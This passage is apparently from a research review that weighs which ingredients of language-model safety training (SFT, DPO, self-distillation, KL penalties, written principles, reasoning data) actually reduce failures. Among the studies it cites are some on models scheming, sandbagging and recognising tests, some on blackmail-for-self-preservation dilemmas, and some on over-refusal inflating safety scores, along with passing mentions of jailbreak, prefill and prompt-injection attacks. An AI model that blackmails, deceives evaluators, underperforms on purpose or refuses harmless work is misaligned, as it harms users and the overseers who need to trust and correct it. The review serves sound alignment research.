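### Removing ingredients from the sycophancy search

Chen and colleagues then repeated the sycophancy search on Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, under three sets of restrictions. The table shows the share of the gap that the best method closed in each search. The feedback benchmark tests whether the model's opinion of a text changes with the user's. The disputes benchmark tests whether the model sides with people who describe their own bad behaviour. The last column follows from the others because the overall score is the geometric mean of three benchmarks.

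| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback | Disputes | Factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, any data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| SFT, unaltered public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| SFT plus KL self-distillation, any data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% | 8.2% |
| Anything | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% | 8.2% |

In self-distillation, a model learns from a frozen copy of itself. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that it must be Sydney. The frozen copy, called the teacher, sees the question without the user's opinion and gives "Canberra" a high probability. The model in training, the student, sees the opinion too. Training reduces the KL divergence between their predictions at every token:

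$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{neutral}},y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{pressured}},y_{<t})\big)$$

The student learns to answer as it would have without the pressure. Nobody has to supply a correct answer, because the model can already produce one.

When the agents could use anything, 74% of their methods also involved activation steering, usually to improve the teacher. To do this, a method finds a direction in the teacher's activations associated with sycophantic answers and pushes the activations the other way while the teacher makes its predictions. The student then learns from a teacher that is less sycophantic than the original model, as in the winning method.

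Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the data. Adding self-distillation closed about two thirds of the gap between SFT with any data and the unrestricted search. Their further claim, that SFT can't express what self-distillation does with any data, is too strong. A developer could sample answers from the teacher, pair them with the pressured prompts, and run SFT on the pairs. On average, the updates would equal those of the formula above on the same answers, and the rules for SFT with any data allowed this. In the same study, the best human proposal for reducing deception was a recipe of this kind, with plain SFT and no KL term. Self-distillation probably did better because it learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas an SFT example contains only the sampled token. The extra information would matter a lot in 30 minutes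 of training.

The scoring also makes the gap look larger. With an ordinary average of the three benchmarks, SFT with any data would score 13% and the unrestricted search 36%, so SFT would reach more than a third of the best score instead of a sixth. The unrestricted search's advantage over self-distillation comes almost entirely from the disputes benchmark.

Each row comes from only one search, on one failure in one model. When Chen and colleagues repeated searches under identical conditions, the results varied by more than the six-to-nine-point differences they were trying to explain in another ablation. Chance could therefore explain both the difference between the two SFT searches and the 7.7-point difference between self-distillation and no restriction. There is stronger evidence that SFT alone does worse. Four other sycophancy searches on the same model let the agents use any method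 but changed other conditions, such as internet access. Their best methods closed between 17% and 34% of the gap, while neither SFT search closed more than 6%.

The researchers also didn't test the restricted searches on the held-out benchmark or with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to draw out a failure over several turns and a judge model scores the conversation. This matters because benchmark gains didn't always carry over to Petri. The winner of the search that closed 34% of the sycophancy gap did worse under Petri than the winner of the ordinary search, and only slightly better than the untrained model.

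Sycophancy was also an unusual choice of failure. For most failures, the agents settled on a single kind of training. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For sycophancy, 98% used self-distillation, and these make up nearly all of the 220 methods in the study that relied mainly on it. Over half of the study's 1,601 methods used SFT, so limiting the agents to SFT would probably have hurt their results much less on the failures where they already preferred it.

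Such agreement among agents is weak evidence that they found the best method. They read the same literature survey and copied from each other, and Chen and colleagues say the agents converged on a method because it dominated the literature on that failure. The agents did switch from SFT to preference optimisation for jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty after it scored better. Only two methods in the study used reinforcement learning, because 30 minutes on one GPU is too little for it, so we can't tell from this search how RLHF would have compared.

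### Changing only the data in a larger model

A second experiment in the same study seems to suggest the opposite. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to reduce all ten failures together in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri result, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. For comparison, Tülu 3, an open post-training pipeline, used about 300,000 preference pairs.

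The 65% is somewhat inflated because it is the best of more than 50 attempts, scored on the same audit that guided the search. Anthropic's full training also has to address many problems besides these ten. Even so, changing the data alone achieved far more here than it did for sycophancy in the 2B model.

Both results can be true because the experiments tested different things. The Opus experiment shows that data alone can produce most of the improvement in that model. It had no arm in which Sonnet could change the objective, so we don't know what a better objective would have added. The sycophancy experiment shows that data was not enough for a small model with half an hour of training.

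The starting models also differed in ways that favour the Opus result. The Opus checkpoint had already gone through supervised training that included alignment data, so 2,400 examples may have been enough to strengthen behaviour it had partly learned. Consistent with this, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach a target score. Qwen3.5-2B had some post-training too, but the researchers picked it because it still did badly on sycophancy. A model as capable as Opus may also generalise further from each example. Running the restricted searches on both the early Opus checkpoint and a later one would help separate these explanations.

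### More data, narrow targets and refusing more

Among methods targeting the same failure, those with more training data mostly did no better. Chen and colleagues could determine the dataset size for 1,449 methods. The median size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. In seven of the ten failures, the rank correlation between dataset size and score was between −0.12 and 0.11. Only power seeking showed a clear benefit from more data. The lowest-scoring tenth of methods for that failure used an average of 286 examples, and the highest-scoring tenth used 530.

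These correlations compare different methods, so they can't show what more data would do for any one method. Experiments that keep the method fixed find that more data helps. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which trains models on examples based on a safety policy, tested 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. Its models resisted attacks better as the amount of data rose, and they outperformed SFT at every size. *When Do Model Internals Help?* also found that DPO improved with more data from either of two sources.

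The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. *PolicyAlign* also compared random prompts with prompts where the policy changed the model's answer most. With the same training budget, the selected prompts raised the share of WildJailbreak attacks that the model resisted from 74% to 88%, and the model complied with about as many harmless requests as before.

An ablation can also give the wrong answer if it relies on a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues scored a search on only one test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but on two others it closed 2.0% and lost 11.9%. They interpret this as the method having learned superficial features of that one benchmark. However, their chart shows it closing 69.4% of the gap on a fourth test, which involves agents using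 tools, so the method did generalise to some unfamiliar attacks. The evidence on jailbreaks is stronger. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark, and all of them improved on it, but their winning methods' average change on the tests they hadn't optimised for was within 0.03 of zero.

Refusing more requests was the easiest way to raise the safety score. In the search scored only on HarmBench, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 80.1% of the gap on that benchmark, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. One model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The same thing happened in week-long searches on two larger models, where a Petri audit scored ten kinds of harm together. For GLM-4-32B, the best acceptable method scored 21.6, while one that failed the over-refusal check scored 48.0. Of the 73 methods rejected in that search, 69 failed this check.

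### Contrast with rejected answers

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compared four versions of OPT-350M, a very small model from Meta: one trained with SFT, one with DPO, one with both and one with neither. A reward model scored each version's answers to 50 harmful and 50 ordinary prompts.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 22% |
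| SFT | 48% | 56% |
| DPO | 36% | 46% |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% |

According to the abstract, combining SFT and DPO did best on every metric, but SFT alone gave more harmless answers. Harmlessness fell by 6 points (three answers) with DPO alone and by 4 points (two answers) when DPO followed SFT. The 95% interval for a difference between two of these models extends about 20 points in each direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether DPO makes the model more or less safe.

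The training was also unequal. SFT made two passes over the data and updated all the weights, while DPO made one pass with LoRA. The combined version received both. The gains in helpfulness over the untrained model are large enough to take seriously. DPO added 24 points when applied to the untrained model but only 10 when applied after SFT. Similarly, problem solving added less to the therapy programme when participants had already learned behavioural activation.

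DPO can also succeed on its training measure without changing anything a user would see. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts, made before any SFT on safety, to use DPO to stop a Brazilian-Portuguese model with a billion parameters from complying with harmful requests. All three failed. In one, which used the model's own answers, the model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly, but the answers it generated freely stayed the same.

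For example, suppose a model complies with probability 0.9 and gives a particular refusal with probability one in a million. With β = 0.1, a DPO margin of 1.0 means the refusal has become about 22,000 times more likely relative to compliance. If these were the only two answers, the model would still comply about 98% of the time. SFT on refusals first would avoid this by making the refusal a likely answer before DPO begins.

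The effect of adding a DPO stage also differs between open pipelines. It can raise or lower refusals, even when safety isn't the stage's main purpose. *Similar Models Learn Differently* reports that the copy of OLMo 2 whose pretraining ended on web text had a refusal rate 15.5 points lower on unsafe XSTest prompts after DPO on human preferences from the website Chatbot Arena. In Apertus, refusals of harmless-looking prompts rose steeply at the DPO stage. DPO can also make refusals more precise. In the Hausa experiment, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* concludes that the model learned to refuse fluently through SFT and learned when to refuse through DPO.

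In a preference pair, the preferred answer seems to matter more than the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve, and that once the two answers differ enough, making the rejected one worse adds little.

How strongly the loss weights the preferred and rejected answers may also matter. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds two components to DPO. One adjusts the weights of the two answers, and the other scales the overall size of the update. On one safety measure, ordinary DPO scored 84.0%, the first component alone raised this to 85.3%, the second alone to 86.6%, and both together to 92.0%. The measured effect of the weights would therefore be 1.3 points in an additive study but 5.4 in a dismantling study of the full method. On another measure, the two effects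 roughly added up. The developers chose one of the method's settings after looking at safety results, so the full method's lead may be partly due to tuning.

### On-policy data

In DPO, the answers in the pairs can come from the model itself, from people or from other models. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied this source but kept the same 10,000 safety prompts. They trained six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded.

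The safest models were trained on pairs of their own answers, the best and the worst as picked by a reward model. Models trained on pairs chosen from several models' answers were less safe. The least safe were trained on pairs in which an answer from a stronger model or a person was paired with one of their own. The source of the answers made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

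Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to recognise style. When GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer and the model wrote the rejected one, a simple classifier could easily tell them apart, and the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. The model could lower the loss by writing more like GPT-4o without becoming safer. This would also explain why better preferred answers don't always help, despite the argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*.

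Direct pairing may also have done worst because it taught the models to avoid their own good refusals. All six models had already had SFT on safety data, so some of their own answers were probably good refusals, and direct pairing labelled these as rejected when it paired them with GPT-4o's answers. This effect can't explain why a mixed pool did worse than the model's own answers, since the reward model chose both the preferred and the rejected answers in each case.

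These self-written answers are on-policy only at the start of training, because they stay fixed while the model changes. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the model on answers it wrote throughout training. A frozen copy of the model, with an added instruction that encouraged it to refuse harmful requests, supplied the target probabilities. They compared this method with SFT on fixed answers from a larger DeepSeek model and with ThinkSafe, which runs SFT on a model's own safe answers. All three methods used the same source of prompts. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on three benchmarks.

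| Model | Before | SFT, DeepSeek's answers | SFT, own answers | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 46.7% | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 40.5% | 13.8% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 34.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 73.3% | 51.1% | 42.0% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 54.8% | 34.4% | 10.0% | 8.8% |

On average, switching to the model's own answers cut the harmful share by 24 points, and on-policy self-distillation cut it by another 5. Part of the 24-point drop may be due to something other than who wrote the answers. ThinkSafe instructs the model to refuse when it writes its training answers, and false refusals rose from an average of 1.6% with DeepSeek's answers to 9.9% with the model's own. ThinkSafe also keeps only answers accepted by the classifier Llama Guard, which was also the judge in the harmfulness tests.

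The smaller drop has several possible causes too. Fu and colleagues changed both the source of the text and the loss function, and they chose the teacher's instruction from 30 candidates. In three models, they trained with instructions that turned between 9% and 78% of the teacher's answers from unsafe to safe, and the more effective the instruction, the safer the student became. As in the sycophancy search, a better teacher improved the result without any change in the objective. Isolating the effect of on-policy data would require training on fixed answers with the same teacher and the same loss.

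On-policy training clearly helped against prefill attacks, which supply the opening of the model's answer. These attacks succeeded less often than with ThinkSafe in all five models, and in the smaller DeepSeek model their success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.6%. But against PAIR, which keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the model's answers, three of the five models did worse than with ThinkSafe.

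### The KL penalty

The effect of a KL term depends on which prompt the frozen copy of the model sees. If it sees the same prompt as the model in training, as with the penalty in RLHF, the term starts at zero and only resists change. If it sees a different prompt, as in self-distillation, the term pulls the model towards new behaviour. The agents in the sycophancy search could use both kinds of term, so their 18.7% doesn't measure the benefit of staying close to the original model.

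The clearest evidence on the penalty is about whether models stay safe when trained for other tasks. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four safety-trained models on maths and programming and tracked 15 aspects of their behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness and power seeking. SFT moved the measures by 5.0 percentage points on average, and reinforcement learning by 1.5. In equivalence tests with a margin of 5 points, 47 of 60 results were equivalent to the original model's after reinforcement learning, compared with 32 after SFT.

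Two of the models were trained using SFT with an added KL penalty, whose strength β was varied. A result counts as shifted if the change was reliably larger than 5 points.

| β | Average change (points) | Shifted results out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.7 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 13 |

SFT with a strong penalty therefore falls between plain SFT and reinforcement learning. The weakest penalty had little effect, which may help explain why Vennemeyer and colleagues saw no protection with a coefficient of 0.001. A strong penalty can also prevent drift by preventing learning, so a comparison is fair only if the models learned the new task equally well.

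*RL's Razor* (2025) argues that this pattern arises because the amount a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, and not on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model learns from its own answers, which favours solutions close to the original model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, meaning that KL divergence accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting. If this relationship held generally, SFT and reinforcement learning would preserve safety equally well whenever they produced the same KL divergence.

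*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much looser relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. It estimated the divergence from only 100 examples, which would weaken the correlation somewhat. But *RL's Razor* relied partly on toy models, and its researchers say they don't know whether the link holds at the scale of frontier models. Distance from the original model probably explains only part of the advantage of reinforcement learning.

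None of these three studies used the penalty during safety training, where the developer wants the model's behaviour to change. About half of the shifts Elcock and colleagues saw after SFT were improvements, and a stronger penalty tended to shrink those too.

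## Do written principles and reasoning add anything beyond good examples?

Most of the ingredients tested so far change which examples a model learns from or how strongly it learns from them. Written principles and reasoning are meant to also teach the model why one answer is better than another. Developers who use them make the strongest claims for a specific factor, but a safety gain could come from any of the several ingredients their methods combine: the text of the principles, a model that criticises answers, labels from a model instead of people, rewritten answers, and reasoning before the answer.

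### How principles get into a model

In Anthropic's original design for constitutional training, developers show the principles to a model that rewrites or ranks answers, then train on the results. The principles themselves never appear in the final training data, so they can only help by producing better examples. Two constitutions that produced the same answers and rankings would produce the same model, apart from random variation.

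Even good examples can leave the reason for an answer unclear. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a single preference label may rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Refusing to write the scam message to the grandmother fits both a rule against deception and a rule against discussing bank accounts. More refusals of bank scams won't distinguish the two rules, but a question about how to open a savings account will, because only the second rule forbids answering it. A developer can teach the intended rule with more varied examples or by training on the reason itself. Training on the reason is worthwhile only if it works better for the same effort.

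### More principles, and critiques that may not matter

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful. They collected its answers to 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harm, then had it criticise and revise each answer four times, using one of 16 principles drawn at random each time. A preference model fitted to human judgments scored how harmless the revisions were.

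Using more principles had no significant effect on these scores. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to produce more varied answers, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they didn't measure the variety. They also tried skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision. This made small models' revisions more harmful, while large models did about as well as before. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its original answers. For large models, the request to revise seems to matter more than the critique.

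Both ablations scored the revised answers rather than models trained on them, so they can't rule out an effect that appears only after training. Neither ablation removed the principles entirely.

In the second stage, crowdworkers judged models trained on model-written harmlessness labels to be more harmless than models trained on human labels. But the human labels were collected under instructions that rewarded evasive answers, whereas workers in the final test were told to prefer answers that explained the objection. The two kinds of model also started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions or a better starting point rather than the change of labeller. When the labelling model reasoned in writing before choosing, the trained model became slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

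### Model labels and human labels on the same answers

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison by having PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, label pairs of answers that humans had already labelled. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of a much smaller PaLM 2 model on each set of labels. Human evaluators rated 88% of the answers harmless after training on model labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the SFT model. On summaries and helpful dialogue, the two kinds of label tied.

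The 12-point lead still has more than one possible cause. The model's labels were probabilities, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for the other, while the human labels recorded only which answer the person preferred. Bai and colleagues had found that probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. The labelling model was also far larger than the model being trained. On summaries, a labeller the same size as the trained model worked nearly as well as the large one. Models trained with their labels won 68% and 71% of comparisons with the SFT model, respectively. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat this check for harmlessness.

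None of this depends much on written principles. Detailed instructions improved the model's agreement with human labels on only some tasks, but asking it to reason before labeling helped consistently.

### One general principle against many specific ones

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran the test that best isolates the effect of the written principles. They wanted to discourage models from expressing five traits, including a desire for power and for self-preservation. They trained one preference model on labels based on 20 principles, four for each trait, and another on labels based on nine phrasings of a single idea, doing what is best for humanity. Both preference models used the same questions, pairs of answers and labelling model, so any difference between them had to come from the principles.

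On nine tests of the targeted traits, the specific principles did slightly better on average. The general ones came close on some traits but did poorly on claims to a personal identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. On two broader tests of harmlessness and honesty, the general principles did better. Each set did better on the tests that its wording fitted more closely, which is good evidence that the labelling model used the text of the principles rather than relying only on a fixed sense of what sounds harmful.

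The general principles worked on the trait tests only with a preference model of 175 billion parameters. Kundu and colleagues also trained a 175B chat model against a reward model that combined general-principle labels with human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless as one trained with ordinary constitutional labels, even though its reward model had no data aimed at ordinary harms. This second comparison isolates the effect of the principles less cleanly, because the two reward models also learned from different questions. A version without the helpfulness labels became evasive when trained too long. Crowdworkers rated it lower for this, but it ranked safest on an automated harmfulness score.

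### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to get the content of the principles into the training data. The developer begins with a reasoning model that has had no safety training and proceeds in four steps:

1. Put the relevant part of the safety specification *c* in the prompt along with a request *x*, and sample some reasoning *z* and an answer *y*.
2. Discard poor samples with the help of a reward model that can consult the specification.
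3. Delete the specification from the prompts and run SFT on what remains.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

The SFT step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,c)}\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)$$

The specification is in the prompt when the training samples are generated, but it is removed before the model is trained on them. Because the model has to reproduce the reasoning (*z*), which cites the rules, it learns to recall them without being shown them. Constitutional training keeps only the answer (*y*) or a ranking of answers.

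OpenAI reports that o1, its first model trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. This comparison can't show whether the specification caused these results, because o1 also differed from the other models in its general training to reason at length. A better control would be the same model trained on reasoning that it wrote without the specification, filtered by the same reward model. If that version were equally safe, writing the reasoning with the specification would have added nothing beyond what a good filter provides.

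*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* uses a similar procedure and argues that explicit guidelines help a model draw on safety knowledge it already has instead of relying on superficial cues. Some unsafe behaviour survives such training, however, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes part of it to the base model.

In 2025, researchers trained o3 and o4-mini the same way, using a specification against covert actions such as lying, hiding broken rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. According to a summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, covert behaviour fell sharply on tests unlike the training data but didn't disappear. Part of the drop probably came from the models recognising that they were being tested. This is a particular problem for training on reasons, since a model trained to reason about rules on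 deception may also get better at spotting a test of deception. Hidden goals could also survive the training, and later training for capability reduced some of the benefit.

### Reasoning data against plain answers

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) ran something close to a factorial trial. They fine-tuned four base models on general examples or on a mixture that included safety examples, each with and without written reasoning before the answer. The table gives the average success rate of attacks, including rewording, persuasion and translation.

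| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| SFT | 39.7% | 32.0% | 33.6% | 41.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 28.5% | 24.0% | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Safety SFT | 26.0% | 11.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| Safety SFT with reasoning | 7.6% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety SFT, then DPO | 9.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Safety SFT with reasoning, then weighted DPO | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

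Adding reasoning to safety SFT lowered the attack success rate in every model, by 12 points on average. It helped most where SFT without reasoning had done little, lowering the rate by 18 points in Llama-2 and 24 points in Mistral. In the two newer Llama models, where plain SFT had worked better, it lowered the rate by less than 4 points.

Reasoning also lowered the rate by 13 points on average when the examples weren't about safety. General practice at reasoning might explain this, but Hu and colleagues found two Phi-4 models built for strong reasoning much less safe than their own. The source of the data might also explain it. Hu and colleagues generated the reasoning examples themselves, whereas plain safety SFT followed earlier work, so the answers probably differed as well as the reasoning. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) has the same problem, because it compares newly generated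 reasoning with existing safe responses that have none. A clean control would train on the new examples with the reasoning deleted, adding more examples to make up the lost tokens.

Adding reasoning to safety training data doesn't by itself make models safer. Llama-3.1-8B trained on SafeChain, another dataset of safety reasoning, had an attack success rate of 25.8%, higher than the 9.2% for safety SFT without reasoning. Jia and colleagues found that SafeChain also made models much worse at ordinary reasoning tasks.

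The DPO results make reasoning look less essential. Plain safety SFT followed by DPO was safer than safety SFT with reasoning in three of the four models, though DPO had the advantage of extra training on pairs built from adversarial prompts. Hu and colleagues object that DPO can reduce general ability, citing a drop in Mistral's score from 48.3% to 41.5%. But the 41.5% and its standard deviation are identical to the figures for Llama-2, which looks like a copying error.

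Their own method, the weighted DPO in the last row, starts from the reasoning model. In about 15% of the failures they inspected, the reasoning and the answer didn't match: sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer, or bad reasoning to a safe one. They therefore score the two parts separately. If *d* is the difference in harmfulness between the preferred and the rejected sample, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{d_{\text{reasoning}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}}+d_{\text{answer}}}\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{reasoning}}_{\text{DPO}}+\frac{d_{\text{answer}}}{d_{\text{reasoning}}+d_{\text{answer}}}\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{answer}}_{\text{DPO}}$$

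If the two samples differ by 1 point in their reasoning and 3 in their answers, the answers get three quarters of the weight. This weighted version of DPO beat standard DPO on the same pairs in Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with plain safety SFT followed by DPO, the full method gained less than half a point in the newer Llama models, which had almost no room to improve. It gained 5.7 points in Llama-2 and 2.9 in Mistral, mostly on translated attacks.

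Hu and colleagues also added a marker to the prompt that made the models skip their reasoning, and the models stayed safe. If this holds generally, much of the benefit of reasoning came from making the training examples better, and the model doesn't need to think through each request before refusing it. This is harder to reconcile with their own explanation that models fail because they refuse without understanding why.

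Their direct evidence for that explanation is a probing experiment. In the first 11 layers, they switched off the attention heads that best separated true answers from false ones. A probe could no longer distinguish true from false, but it could still distinguish safe from unsafe almost perfectly. This shows that the safety distinction is easy to read from the activations. But the experiment is weak evidence about reasoning, because probes for true and false were already close to chance in those layers, so the choice of heads may have been partly arbitrary.

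### The same conduct with better reasons

Refusing a scam is fairly simple to learn. Reasons should matter more in unfamiliar situations. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme published two studies of such situations in May 2026. Both used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can protect itself or its goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts of similar dilemmas, keeping only those in which the assistant behaved well. For some datasets, they added instructions to the prompt while generating the answers, such as to weigh the agent's role carefully and oppose deception, then removed them before training. They also built a quite different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant advises them.

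| Training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, written with the best added instructions | About 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

The second and third rows come closest in this literature to holding the demonstrated behaviour fixed. In both, every transcript showed good conduct and Claude wrote the answers. The better answers discussed the ethics of the situation openly, while the others often just did the task. Results were similar when each dataset had 8,000 transcripts, though the answers may still have differed in length. The models had hidden reasoning turned off, so the effect comes from explanations in the visible answer.

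Training on 3 million tokens of advice data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas. The model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader audit, which is more convincing than a low score on scenarios so close to the training data.

The last row tests the combined effect of consulting written principles and writing a second draft. In the final step of making the advice data, Claude reread each transcript next to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it. Without this step, almost the whole gain vanished. But no arm had Claude rewrite the answers without the constitution, so their effects can't be separated. The first drafts had already come from a prompt that encouraged answers in line with the constitution, and training on them achieved very little. The gain evidently depended on the quality of the answers, which a principle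 in the prompt didn't guarantee.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They aren't sure what the stories need to contain, and say any stories about kind and ethical AI might work. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas some of the benefit in the study of covert actions did not. But this reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, so it was a much easier test of durability than training for capability would be.

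### Identical examples, different principles

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) introduced the principles in a separate training stage, before any fine-tuning on example conversations. In that stage, they trained a model on synthetic documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it.

In their first experiment, they wrote two specifications that recommend the same cheeses, one because they are affordable and the other because they are American. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one of the specifications, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability specification then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

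This is strong evidence that stated reasons can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, because the examples were the same for both specifications and each specification served as a control for the other. But the experiment involved harmless preferences and examples chosen to be ambiguous.

The second experiment used the blackmail-style dilemmas. The specification covered self-preservation in depth, and the fine-tuning data was simple one-turn conversations. The middle column of the table is based on the SFT stage of deliberative alignment.

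| Model | Before | SFT with reasoning | Documents, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents totaled 41 million tokens, and the models in the middle column got no replacement text. Some of the difference could therefore come from the extra training, or from so much text about AI systems that behave well. Still, training on the documents followed by SFT without reasoning also worked better than SFT with reasoning but no documents.

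To test what a specification should contain, Li and colleagues then wrote five rules and extended them in two ways, by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding more detailed subrules. The two extended versions were equally long, and all three versions used the same amount of training data. Both extensions reduced misalignment, so it isn't clear that explanations generalise better than detail. The extensions differed more in how often the models twisted a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, this fell from 20% with the bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, it fell from 6% with the bare rules to 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations.

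*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) favours supplementing rules with varied cases. It describes training models by reinforcement learning to reason about such cases, and concludes that diverse cases generalise better than a fixed list of rules. If so, explaining a rule may help partly because good explanations include examples.

### A constitution about something else

The cheese experiment and the fall in twisted rules support the view that principles themselves improve generalisation. The opposing view is that principles are an easy way to get a capable model to write good data. Two results support this view: large models revised equally well without critiques, and one model stayed safe when it skipped its reasoning. Fu and colleagues' result on self-distillation is also consistent with it, since a more effective instruction to the teacher produced a safer student that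 never saw the instruction.

Testing an irrelevant constitution would help to separate the two views. For the rewriting step, Claude could redraft each answer using a style guide of the same length instead of the constitution. If the trained model were just as safe, the gain would come from the redrafting rather than the principles. For labels, a developer could shuffle the principles, so that the labelling model judges a request about fraud by a principle about privacy. For documents, the control would be 41 million tokens about a specification that has nothing to do with self-preservation. A smaller test could compare a model trained with the 15 principles that *C3AI* (2025) selected from Anthropic's 58 with a model trained with 15 picked at random.

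None of the experiments above trained a model for safety on irrelevant principles. Kundu and colleagues changed the principles while keeping the answers fixed, but both sets of principles were relevant. Kutasov and colleagues tested the opposite kind of instruction, to stop at nothing to achieve a goal. Keeping it in the prompt while training on good answers lowered misalignment further. Only the prompts in the training data changed, so this doesn't show what a model would learn from answers written under bad principles.

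A capable labelling model has already learned a good deal about harm from its own training, so its labels may reflect that training even when the principle it is given is useless. A null result would therefore show that this labeller didn't need the text, but a weaker labeller might still need it.

Li and colleagues' data also suggest that the two views are closer than they sound, because enough well-reasoned examples can supply much of what the documents did, though more of them are needed. When they varied the amount of fine-tuning from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, models trained on the documents first did better at every size. These models matched the others with 40 to 60 times fewer plain examples or, on Qwen3, 10 times fewer examples with reasoning. With the most data, however, SFT with reasoning caught up on Qwen3, and both versions came close to zero misalignment. This doesn't prove that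 examples can always replace principles, since the experiment used only one training seed and the test had become too easy.

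## How should a dismantling study of safety training be designed and read?

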